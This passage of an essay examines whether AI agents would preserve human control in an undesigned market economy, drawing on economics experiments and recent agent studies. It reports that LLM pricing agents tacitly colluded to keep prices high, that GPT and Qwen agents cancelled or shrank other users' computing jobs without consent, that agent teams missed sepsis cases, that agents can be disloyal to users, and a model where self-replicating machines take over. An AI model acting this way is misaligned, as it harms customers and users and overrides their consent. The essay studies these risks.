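The condition λ > 1 + 3α concerns how much the cafés and head office produce together, not how they divide it. A manager who owns her café can threaten to run it without head office. Under central ownership she loses that threat, and once head office has recorded what she knows, it may not need her. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people in this position to have less bargaining power and less reason to learn skills. They also warn that firms that grow rich through AI could spend more on lobbying, and that firms that supply the public's information could influence what people believe. Ferguson feared that thinking would become a separate trade, and in the 1980s the managers at Mrs. Fields already did little of the thinking behind their work.

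Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say the political danger depends less on centralisation than on whether those in charge have to answer to anyone. Voters could in principle choose the aims of a plan, each with one vote regardless of wealth, and assemblies of ordinary citizens might help settle the details. People would then control the economy more deliberately than most ever have. But the authority would have to keep obeying voters after it no longer needed their work or knowledge, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would.

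The evidence so far points more to large firms than to a planned society. In that case, each head office would direct its own company and most people would make fewer of the decisions that shape the economy, but nobody would direct the economy as a whole. Walmart's managers, for example, can decide what every Walmart store stocks but have no control over Amazon's prices.

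## The view that AI agents join an order nobody designs

Some writers expect AI agents to become new buyers and sellers in an order that still has no designer. If AI systems ran both Walmart and Amazon, for example, the two companies would still compete in a market that neither controlled.

The best argument for this view is that AI adds to what a planner would have to know. A ministry could use AI to follow every shop in the country, but the shops could also use AI to change their prices and plans faster. Tomašev and colleagues observe that nobody may be able to see the overall state of a system whose agents belong to many people and organisations. They expect these agents to trade in the ordinary economy, because keeping them apart would take an agreement that no company or government can make alone.

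Programmers have already met a small version of the planning problem inside the computer, where a planner has every advantage.

### Programs that pay rent

The first computers ran small programs that one person could plan in full. As programs grew, one part would change data that another part relied on, so programmers began to give each part data that no other part could read or alter. Miller and Drexler (1988) argue in *Markets and Computation* that computer science had in effect reinvented property rights. They quote Hayek, who thought that a protected sphere lets people make the fullest use of what they know.

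Operating systems still shared out memory and processing time by central rules. One common rule gave every running process an equal turn, so a program could take time from others by splitting itself into several processes. Miller and Drexler proposed that programs should instead bid for processing time, pay rent for memory, charge one another for services and pass their costs on to the user. A program whose services nobody wanted could not pay its rent and would lose its place in memory.

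Suppose a program has worked out an answer that other programs often ask for. It can store the answer or work it out again each time. Storing it is cheaper if

s < rc,

where s is the hourly rent for the memory, r is the number of requests per hour and c is the cost of working out the answer once. With five requests an hour and a cost of 1 each time, the program keeps the answer when the rent is 3 and deletes it when the rent rises to 6. Like the cannery that gave up tin, it doesn't need to know who else wants the memory.

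Miller and Drexler did not want every small piece of code to bargain over prices, because keeping accounts also takes computing power. They expected small programs to group into something like firms, and simple programs to hire more sophisticated ones to negotiate for them. A companion paper, *Comparative Ecology* (1988), compared markets with biological ecosystems as ways to evolve better programs than people could design directly.

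In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) have since built a market of this kind from copies of one language model with different instructions. At each step the highest bidder acts and pays its bid to whichever agent acted before it, so an agent can earn money by leaving the problem in a state that another agent wants to take over. Rich agents produce new variants of themselves, and bankrupt ones disappear. On a set of mathematics problems, the market scored 57.0% in its best run and 43.9% on average, while one unrestricted copy of the model scored 51.9%, so the market did not reliably beat the single copy. Human preferences enter this economy only when the researchers decide which answers earn a reward.

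Miller and Drexler relied on something similar on a larger scale. They saw no moral reason to give simple programs freedom, but thought a market of programs would serve people because users' payments would decide which programs prospered. They also imagined programs leasing space, buying hardware as an investment and hiring people to solve problems that needed human insight. Some of the spending in the market would then depend on a program's judgement of what was worth buying.

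### Two travellers and one flat

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, a factory and its neighbours could agree among themselves how much smoke to allow. They rarely do, because it costs too much to find everyone affected, negotiate a deal and enforce it. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, expects AI agents to remove most of these costs. If a child on your street has asthma, your agent could announce a high price for diesel lorries to drive past. A delivery company's agent would compare this "clean air fee" with the cost of another route. If a neighbour in labour had to get to hospital, everyone's agents would drop their prices at once. Krier wrote the essay in a personal capacity, but he leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, where Tomašev and colleagues also work.

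Tomašev and colleagues describe a more ordinary transaction, in which two people's agents try to book the same holiday accommodation. Suppose Anna and Ben each need a flat for the same week. An owner has one flat by the beach and one in town, and charges 600 for either. The most that each flat is worth to them is:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Beach flat | 900 | 1,000 |
| Town flat | 700 | 650 |

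Anna's agent first has to learn what she wants, and most of the human knowledge enters at this step. Anthropic's *Project Deal* was a one-week marketplace for the company's employees. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (2026), AI agents interviewed the 69 participants about what they wanted to buy and sell, their target prices and how they would like their agents to negotiate. Anna's agent interviews her in the same way and correctly concludes that the beach is worth 200 more to her than the town.

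Anna's agent reserves the beach flat. Ben's agent arrives a minute later and asks what she would take to give it up. Anna gains from any payment above 200, and Ben gains if he pays less than 350. The agents settle on 275, and neither has to know why the other's client likes the beach. A third party holds Ben's money until the owner's agent confirms the swap, and then Anna gets her payment and the town flat.

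Anna gets the 275 because a rule lets her sell her reservation, and the agents did not make that rule. If reservations were not transferable, the owner's agent could raise the price of the beach flat to 875. Ben would still take it and Anna would still choose the town, but the owner would have the extra 275. Krier acknowledges that somebody has to decide who starts with which rights, and that this affects who ends up richer.

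Agents could miss what people know in several ways. Perhaps Anna's father uses a wheelchair and can reach the sea only from the beach flat, and nobody asked about him. If that makes the beach flat worth 500 more to her and her agent still accepts 275, the flat goes to the person who values it less. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* mentions research finding that central matching works well when people can easily describe what they want, but breaks down when their wants depend on context. Language models should help, since people can explain what they want in ordinary sentences instead of ticking boxes on a form.

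Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, report a less encouraging result from a model of matchmaking by imperfect AI copies of people. When enough traits matter, a person does better by meeting two people than by letting a copy search through an unlimited number.

Anna may also not know what she wants until she looks around. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) list forming preferences first among a consumer's tasks in using a market. If Anna browses, she may discover that she would love a cabin in the mountains, but an agent that has learned from her last five holidays may show her only beaches.

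Hadfield and Koh explain that prices in a large market still reflect what people want when agents make mistakes, provided the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Suppose 10,000 agents each misjudge the value of a beach holiday, typically by 50 in either direction. The average error is then about 50/√10,000, or 0.5, which hardly affects the price. But if every agent runs on the same model, and that model overrates beaches by 20, the average is wrong by 20 however many agents take part. Prices would then partly reflect the model's bias. People share prejudices too, but these don't usually all come from a single source.

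### Who answers for an agent

Hayek thought that whether an undesigned order is beneficial depends on the general rules its members follow. For AI agents, the most important of these concern identity, liability, property and contract.

Traders who know one another have little need for legal identity. Hadfield and Koh recount that the state of Qin, in ancient China, imposed surnames so that it could tax and conscript people, and they note that AI agents had nothing comparable in 2025, when they wrote. An agent can be harder to recognise than a human stranger because it can copy itself or return under another name. Miller and Drexler saw that a blacklist is useless if agents can easily get new names, so traders would have to look for agents with good records. A newcomer with no record could post a bond. If it could gain g by cheating and would lose a bond of B with probability p, the bond deters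 it when pB > g. For example, a bond of 100 deters an agent from cheating to gain 40 if the chance of losing the bond is above 40%.

It is harder to decide who should pay when an agent causes a loss. Hadfield and Koh discuss a rule under which every agent has a registered person or firm that is responsible for everything it does. But the law seldom holds people responsible for what they could not have foreseen, and someone who tells an agent to make a million dollars can foresee very little. The law could also treat the agent as a legal person, like a company, with assets that a court can seize. When many agents cause a loss together, Tomašev and colleagues would let the law treat the whole group as one accountable body.

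Property rules decide whether Anna can sell her reservation, and whether people have a right to quiet or a right to make noise. Krier would start from the rights that courts have already developed and let democratic politics change them. He concedes that easy bargaining does not make the result fair, since a poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because the farmer needs the cash. An owner with the right to block a project can also demand an inflated payment. To discourage this, Krier would tax people on the values they claim, so someone who says a house is worth $10 million in order to stop a building would pay tax on $10 million.

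Contracts also need someone to enforce them. Krier wants the state to be a "framework guarantor" that provides courts, protects basic rights and bans things nobody should be able to buy permission for, such as making a dangerous pathogen. Within the law, each company that supplies agents would set its own terms. *The Coasean Singularity* adds that much will depend on whether agents work within one platform or across several. If Anna's agent can trade only on one company's platform, that company's rules may affect her more than most laws do.

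Agents trade too fast for people to check each deal. Tomašev and colleagues propose that AI overseers should watch the market, automated adjudicators should freeze suspicious transactions, and human experts should hear only the most difficult or important cases. This is probably the only practical arrangement at such speeds, but it weakens the claim that people control an undesigned order through its rules. People need to know how a rule is working to change it sensibly, and most of their information would come from AI systems.

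Tomašev and colleagues also want to direct agents towards social goals, for instance with special currencies that reward work on a chosen problem. This goes beyond general rules of the kind Hayek described, such as a requirement that every agent register, which leave agents free to pursue their own ends. A currency that agents can earn only by cutting pollution promotes an end that somebody has chosen for them. That end may be good, but a market designed around it is closer to what Hayek called an organization.

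### Should lawmakers wait?

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that lawmakers should rarely write special rules for new technologies, including AI. He applies Hayek's case against planners to legislatures. To write good rules for AI, legislators would have to know how it will develop and how millions of people weigh convenience against risk. People often do not know this themselves until they have to choose; Dickinson's example is deciding how much fire insurance to buy. Legislators also depend on technology companies for expert advice, and these companies tend to recommend standards that they already meet and their smaller rivals do not.

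Dickinson would rather let courts apply the existing law of contract, fraud and injury. Courts have dealt with puzzling machines before. After some Toyota cars accelerated without warning, a federal court in California let a claim go ahead in 2013 even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify the precise software bug.

This is a strong argument against a law that told agents how to negotiate or what to charge, but a weaker one against a register of agents. Keeping a register doesn't require knowing what holidays people like, and a court can't enforce a contract against an agent that nobody can trace. Judges who applied the old law would also still be making rules for AI case by case, because they would have to decide whether to treat an agent as its user's tool, a defective product or something else.

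A judge usually learns more about a particular dispute than a legislature could have predicted, but only after somebody has suffered a loss. Agents could repeat a mistake thousands of times before the first hearing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest testing agent markets on a small scale first, for example by using them to manage electricity on a university campus or share out water in one farming district. Lawmakers who can't predict how a rule will work could then drop it if it works badly, before it applies to everyone. Small trials may still miss problems that appear only when millions of agents trade with one another.

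### Agents for people, for firms and for themselves

*Agentic Economy* (2026) describes a future in which every consumer has an "assistant agent" and every business has "service agents". Other agents may act only for themselves. All of these agents would join an order nobody designs, but how reassuring that is depends on whose wants they bring to it.

When an AI agent acts for Anna, it takes over the haggling, which few people would miss, but she still decides what she wants and the money is still hers. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, hopes that such agents will be people's "faithful representatives". If they are, the market will still receive human inputs, perhaps including some that people never had time to express before.

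*The Coasean Singularity* predicts that firms will design the agents and make money from them, so the agents may not be loyal to their users. Anna's agent might favour owners who pay its maker a commission. Krier replies that people will abandon disloyal agents because switching will be easy, but they will do so only if they can see the disloyalty. If Anna's agent accepts 210 for her reservation when Ben would have paid 340, she is still better off than before and has no reason to complain. Miller and Drexler proposed a partial solution, in which rating services test sellers by posing as ordinary customers. A similar service could give several agents the same task and publish the results.

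Richer people may also have better agents. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which more capable agents got better deals for their users. Krier suggests that governments or charities could provide everyone with a basic agent, much as courts provide public defenders. Tomašev and colleagues consider giving each user the same amount of a special currency to spend on shared resources such as computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A division of resources passes his "envy test" if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and unspent money to their own. Tomašev and colleagues admit that a better agent might still bid more cleverly. An equal budget for computing power also wouldn't help Anna outbid Ben for a flat.

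An agent that buys tin for the cannery serves the cannery's owners, and it learns what Anna wants only from what she buys. Competition gives the agent a reason to please her, just as it gives a human manager one. But an agent told to raise profits may also look for ways to exclude rivals, as the woollen manufacturer at Abbeville did.

Agents could also change how much of the economy is a market. In 1937 Coase explained that firms exist because it is often cheaper to give instructions than to negotiate every task. If agents make negotiation cheap, firms could buy more from outside and shrink. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents may also make large firms cheaper to run, since agents communicate almost instantly and people can design them not to shirk. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a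 few giants. It is unclear which effect would be stronger. The giants would still trade in an order nobody designed, but Anna might have fewer firms to choose from.

The view is least reassuring for agents that hold resources themselves. Tomašev and colleagues discuss proposals for self-governing software that would run energy grids or maintain fleets of robots. Such agents could honor their contracts and respond sensibly to prices without serving anything that people want.

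Hadfield and Koh summarise an extreme case, a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some defective machines multiply too fast, and buyers can't reliably tell them from sound ones, so prices don't keep them out of the market. In every stable outcome, the defective machines take over, machines make more machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

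Defenders of the view can reply that inspections and a register might help buyers learn to tell the machines apart. They can also reply that an independent agent has to earn its money, which means pleasing people as long as people do most of the spending. The second reply is a good one for the early stages, but it becomes weaker as agents earn more from one another and households lose purchasing power.

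Liability law could make such agents more common. If an agent has to pay damages out of its own assets, the law must first allow it to own some. A bond posted by its human owner would also protect Ben if an agent took his money and kept the flat, and the agent's earnings would still belong to a person.

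## What experiments show about markets without human judgement

Markets of people and markets of AI agents are hard to compare outside the laboratory because too much else differs between them. In a laboratory, an economist can keep the goods and the rules the same and change only who trades. Researchers have tried this with students, with programs that bid at random and, more recently, with language models. The results bear on all three views of what human minds contribute to an undesigned order.

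### Students with secret numbers

In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962), the American economist Vernon Smith described ten small markets from a series he had started in 1955. He gave each buyer a card showing the most they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller a card showing the least they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. Anyone could call out a bid or an offer, or accept one. Economists call this a double auction because buyers and sellers both name prices. After five or ten minutes the market closed, then opened again with the same cards.

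In the first test, eleven buyers had cards running from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers had the same set. If each buyer had traded with the seller holding the same number, all of them would have traded but nobody would have gained anything. The largest possible total gain, $7.50, comes from six trades at a price of $2.00. No trader could have worked this out from one card. Yet the average price was $1.80 in the opening period, $2.02 in the third and $2.03 in the last two, with five to seven trades each time.

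Prices moved strongly towards the predicted level in eight of the ten tests. In one test, the predicted price was $10.75, and the average price rose from $5.29 to $10.90 over four periods.

In the first exception, every seller had the same card, $3.10, and prices settled about 20 cents too high because no seller was keener than the rest to sell. Vernon Smith later repeated this test with cash payments, including a few cents for completing any trade, and by the third period every sale was at $3.10. The second exception, in which only sellers could name prices, was the clearest failure. Some buyers overpaid at the start, then refused high offers for the rest of the test, and prices stayed below the predicted level.

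Vernon Smith's 1982 paper *Markets as Economizers of Information* examined what he called the Hayek hypothesis, that a market can reach competitive prices and realise the gains from trade even though information is scattered, nobody directs the market and traders try to influence prices. Al-Ubaydli and Boettke (2010) quote his conclusion that evidence from three double-auction settings was consistent with the hypothesis. In *Competition with indivisibilities and few traders*, Zheng, Martinelli and Wang cite experiments in which markets with as few as eight traders reached full efficiency. But *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports that prices consistently move away from the competitive level when some traders have market power.

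These experiments tested only part of what Hayek believed. Knowledge was scattered among the traders, but it was not tacit, since each trader could read their share off a card. The traders also had nothing to discover, and their cards stayed the same for several periods, whereas Hayek thought economic problems arise only because things change.

### Programs that bid at random

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested whether the result depended on the students' shrewdness in seeking a profit. They replaced the students with programs that had no memory or strategy and named random prices. In one version, the programs could name any price. In the other, a budget kept buyers from bidding more than their cards allowed and sellers from asking for less than theirs allowed. Business students traded under the same conditions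 for comparison.

The random programs with a budget captured about 99% of the possible gains on average, roughly as much as the students. The programs without a budget did much worse, and captured less than half of the possible gains in one of the five markets.

The tin market shows how a budget can do so much. Suppose one unit is left, and the seller will take the first bid of 18 or more. On each turn, chance decides whether the radio maker or the lamp workshop bids, and that firm names a random price between zero and its own limit. The radio maker's limit is 30, so it reaches 18 on 12/30, or 40%, of its turns. The workshop's limit is 20, so it reaches 18 on only 2/20, or 10%. The radio maker is four times as likely to get the tin, and gets it 80% of the time. The average gain, over the 18 that the seller needs, is

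0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10,

out of a possible 12. If both firms could name any price up to 40, each would win half the time and the average gain would be 7.

Dave Cliff, a British computer scientist, objected in *Minimal-Intelligence Agents for Bargaining Behaviors in Market-Based Environments* (1997) that the random programs' average price matches the competitive one only when supply and demand are roughly mirror images of each other, as in Vernon Smith's first test. If every seller has a card for $3.10, random offers fall anywhere from $3.10 upwards, so the average price is too high, and the programs never learn to lower it. Cliff built programs that learned by adjusting their profit margins after seeing which bids and offers other traders accepted. These converged on the competitive price much as people do.

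Cliff's criticism is mainly about prices, so it doesn't undermine Gode and Sunder's main result, which is about efficiency. But it shows that their markets needed a little intelligence to produce reliable prices. Gjerstad and Dickhaut (1995), in *Price Formation in Double Auctions*, had already proposed trading strategies that lead to prices at or near the competitive level.

In 2001 Rajarshi Das and three colleagues at IBM let improved versions of both kinds of program trade against people. *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* reports markets with six programs and six human traders, in which the programs made about 20% more profit than the people. Prices also stayed away from the competitive level longer than in all-human or all-program markets. The programs were simple by today's standards, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest, but it gave early evidence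 that people who trade for themselves may lose out to people who have a program trade for them.

### The numbers on the cards

All these experiments measure efficiency as the gains that traders achieved divided by the largest gains possible. The gains depend on the numbers that the experimenter wrote on the cards. A market scores 100% when the goods go to whoever holds the highest numbers, whatever the reason for those numbers.

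Suppose the lamp workshop's limit rises from 20 to 40 because its customers have become richer. Its bids now reach 18 on 55% of its turns, and it gets the tin about 58% of the time instead of 20%, though the programs are as mindless as before. Now suppose the workshop closes and a machine with the same limit of 40 takes its place, buying tin to build more machines. The machine would get the tin just as often, and the experimenter would record the same efficiency.

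Gode and Sunder removed human judgement from the bidding but kept a human input, the limit on each card, which stands for everything a buyer knows and wants. Their result supports the view that a market of AI agents could coordinate buyers and sellers very well. It is not evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because the price also coordinated buyers and sellers in the electricity example while the households' share fell.

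### What AI agents infer from a price

A firm deciding how much tin to buy needs only the price and its own limit. Finding out whether the mine is exhausted is harder, because a trader has to infer what other traders know from what they buy and sell. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can do this.

Three AI agents trade an asset that pays 1 if a company's profits pass a certain level and 0 if they don't. The answer depends on three facts, such as whether sales in one country exceeded a million. Each fact is equally likely to be yes or no, and no agent knows all three. The agents take turns to trade with an automatic market maker, which sets the price of a Yes share at

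p = e^(ηq_Y) / (e^(ηq_Y) + e^(ηq_N)),

where q_Y and q_N are the numbers of Yes and No shares outstanding and η determines how far each trade moves the price. Under this rule, an agent that maximises its expected profit for the current round will move the price to its own estimate of the probability of Yes.

In the easiest version, the asset pays if at least two of three facts are yes, and each agent knows one fact. All three are yes. The first agent reasons that at least one of the other two is probably yes, and moves the price to 0.75. The next agent can infer that the first agent's fact was yes, because a no would have led to a price of 0.25. Its own fact is yes too, so it moves the price to 1.

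The hardest version turns this around. The asset pays if exactly two facts are yes, and each agent knows two of them. Call the facts A, B and C, and suppose that Agent 1 is ignorant of A, Agent 2 of B and Agent 3 of C. All three are yes again, so the asset is worthless. The agents could work this out as follows:

1. Agent 1 sees two yeses. The asset pays only if A is no, so Agent 1 sets the price at 0.5.
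2. Agent 2 also sees two yeses and learns nothing about B from the price. It leaves the price at 0.5.
3. Agent 3 considers what would have happened if C were no. Agent 1 would have set the price at 0 if B had been no as well, so Agent 2 could have inferred from a price of 0.5 that B was yes. Agent 2 would then have known that exactly two facts were yes and moved the price to 1. It did not, so C must be yes, and Agent 3 moves the price to 0.

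In January 2026 Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets with eight models. In the two easier versions, the final price in the median market gave the true outcome a probability of almost 1. That probability fell to 0.73 in the hard version and 0.5 in the very hard one, no better than a coin toss. In April Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the most capable models. The table gives the share of markets in which the final price was within 0.1 of the truth.

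| Version | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the very hard version, about 10% of the April models' markets ended at a confidently wrong price, compared with 30% for all the January teams. But two-thirds of the April models' markets ended close to 0.5, where the price is uninformative. Neither letting the agents post public comments nor telling them what had happened in earlier markets made a measurable difference.

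Earlier experiments suggest that people rarely manage more than two steps of such reasoning either. No people traded in Galanis's markets, so the comparison is indirect, and developers have released stronger models since April. The results suggest that AI agents can combine scattered facts into a price, at least when the inference takes few steps. But Galanis gave the agents their facts. In a real market somebody has to find out that sales rose or that a mine flooded, and many of these facts are about people.

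Agents made more profit when their own model scored higher on general tests of ability, and less when the group's average score was higher. If richer people have better agents, as some worry, those agents may earn their extra profit from other people's agents.

### Pricing programs that keep prices high

Adam Smith wrote that people in the same trade seldom meet without the conversation ending in a conspiracy to raise prices. Pricing programs may be able to collude on higher prices without communicating.

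Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products and leave their prices to learning programs. Each program remembers the last prices, tries different responses and gradually favours those that have earned the most. The researchers did not instruct the programs to cooperate or give them any way to communicate. They measured the outcome by

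Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit the firms made, π_N is what they would make if they competed and π_M is what they would make if they set prices together as a monopoly. If these figures were 37, 20 and 40, Δ would be 17/20, or 85%. That is about what the programs achieved in the main experiment. With four firms, Δ was still above 50%.

The programs had learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to lower its price, the other responded by lowering its price too, and over the next few rounds both prices went back up. Cutting prices was therefore unprofitable, much as in a human cartel.

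These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, so the danger seemed remote, but language models are much quicker. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms, and prices rose above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Agents charged less when their instructions mentioned that undercutting a rival usually sells more, but their prices still tended to stay above the competitive level. The agents' written plans included the aim of avoiding a price war.

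In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied real petrol stations in Germany. Where two stations competed only with each other, margins rose by more than a quarter if both seemed to have adopted pricing software, but hardly changed if only one had. The researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, so this evidence is less direct than a simulation. Galanis also cites simulations in which trading programs in financial markets collude.

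Coordination survives without human judgement in these experiments too, but here sellers coordinate against their customers. The simulations represent customers only as a formula for how much people buy at each price, whereas real customers might switch to another product, complain to a regulator or send their own agents to bargain. Competition authorities would have a harder task than usual, though, because laws against price-fixing generally require an agreement, and these sellers have not made one.

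### One agent each, or one for everybody

The holiday flats in the previous section went to Anna and Ben because their agents could pay each other. People's agents will often share things they can't buy and sell, such as a calendar or a computing budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of handling this. In one, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. In the other, a single agent served everybody.

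The experiments used 77 scenarios in four settings. Researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs, and programmers had to merge their corrections into shared software before a deadline. Urgent patients needed appointments at a full clinic, and groups of friends ordered food or booked trips together. The table shows results for two of Anthropic's models. For the computing budget and the software, the figures are percentages of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they are the percentage of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the patient who had to move.

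| Setting | Model | Separate agents | One shared agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 64% |
| Computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% |
| Software deadline | Claude Opus 5 | 81% | 92% |
| Software deadline | Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 84.3% |
| Clinic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In each group order or booking scenario, one user made a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

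The reasons differed between settings. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. In the group orders, the request was nearly always sent to the agent responsible for the order, but that agent often placed the order before the message had reached its context, the text it works from. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured 73% of the requests, compared with 46% in a rerun without the block.

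This is weaker evidence for central direction than it first appears, because the shared agent had an easy version of the planner's task. It served a few dozen users at most, and they told it what they needed without exaggerating. The separate agents also had no prices. A researcher with an unimportant job couldn't sell part of the budget to someone with an urgent one, which is how a market would have dealt with the shortage. Hayek would not have been surprised that agents without prices failed to find the most valuable use of a scarce resource.

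The separate agents could also do very well with better rules. At the clinic, firmer instructions about booking patients the same day and acting on information from relatives raised the Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the shared agent, which did not receive the same instructions. The clinic's agents could all read and write patient notes, so they could respond to traces left by others, as the walkers in Stuttgart did. Opus 5 teams that had only the notes and the calendar did better than teams that could also message each other.

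Paliskara and colleagues' scoring of the computing budget comes closer to what people want than a card does. They assigned a value to each job but did not show it to the agents, which had to judge a job's importance from what the user wrote about deadlines and consequences. The total score still does not show whether agents interfered with other users' jobs, which users would care about. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, but a researcher whose job was cancelled by someone else's agent might not regard this as an improvement.

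### A manager and eight coders

If large firms hand their work to teams of AI agents, the agents will follow a plan, so Hayek would call such a team an organization. It can fail to serve what people want for reasons specific to organizations. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same task to one agent and to a team of nine, a manager and eight coders that ran on the same model.

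One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two goals: to catch at least 95% of the cases, and to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of

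(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445,

so the agents had to choose between lives and money.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a different task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points, so observing its team on one task would not have shown how it would behave on the other.

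The teams failed largely because each coder kept to its own part. Ferguson had made a similar complaint about government offices. A team was less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem if it did notice. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. The gap fell to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

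A group chat helped somewhat in the sepsis task with the two most capable models, but it did not reliably help with the news task. Having agents review one another's work did little. The best remedy combined a written safety document from the manager with a named safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the whole program and had permission to change any part of it. This brought teams close to the single agent's standard in nearly every case.

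All the models came from Anthropic, so other models may fail differently. One of them also classified the agents' behaviour from the transcripts. The standard is also questionable, because no doctor or patient chose the single agent's balance between lives and money, which Srinivasan and colleagues treat as the right one.

### What a better test would measure

A better experiment would start with wants that people already have, as Anthropic's Project Deal did. The researchers would then need to find out how well the result served those people, without relying on the figures the agents used.

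The example of Anna and Ben shows how much difference this could make. By their agents' figures, the swap produced the highest possible total, 1,000 + 700 = 1,700, so an experimenter who used these figures would report an efficiency of 100%. But if her father's wheelchair made the beach flat worth 500 more to Anna, the total without the swap would have been 1,400 + 650 = 2,050, and the agents achieved only 83% of that. To find this out, the experimenter would have to ask Anna, preferably after the holiday.

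The experiment should also run long enough for money to change hands many times. Some agents would trade on behalf of people, and others would keep what they earned and spend it on their own projects. Researchers could then record both how efficiently the agents traded and what share of the goods ended up with people. If efficiency stayed near 100% while that share kept falling, the results would be laboratory evidence for the central claim of Kulveit and colleagues. If the share held steady under ordinary property and liability rules, the results would support their critics.

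The most direct test would be to change what people want halfway through an experiment. When a university moves its canteen, people soon wear new paths across the lawn. Researchers could create a similar change in a market by giving half the participants a real reason to want something different, then measuring how far production shifts and how long it takes. They could compare three markets: one where people trade for themselves, one where agents trade for them, and one where many of the agents have money of their own. This would measure unsteered human control directly by showing how much the outcome still depends on what people want.

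Such an experiment would be expensive. Paliskara and colleagues used about 3.4 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) to run 74 of their scenarios once with teams of Opus 5 agents, even without real people as users.
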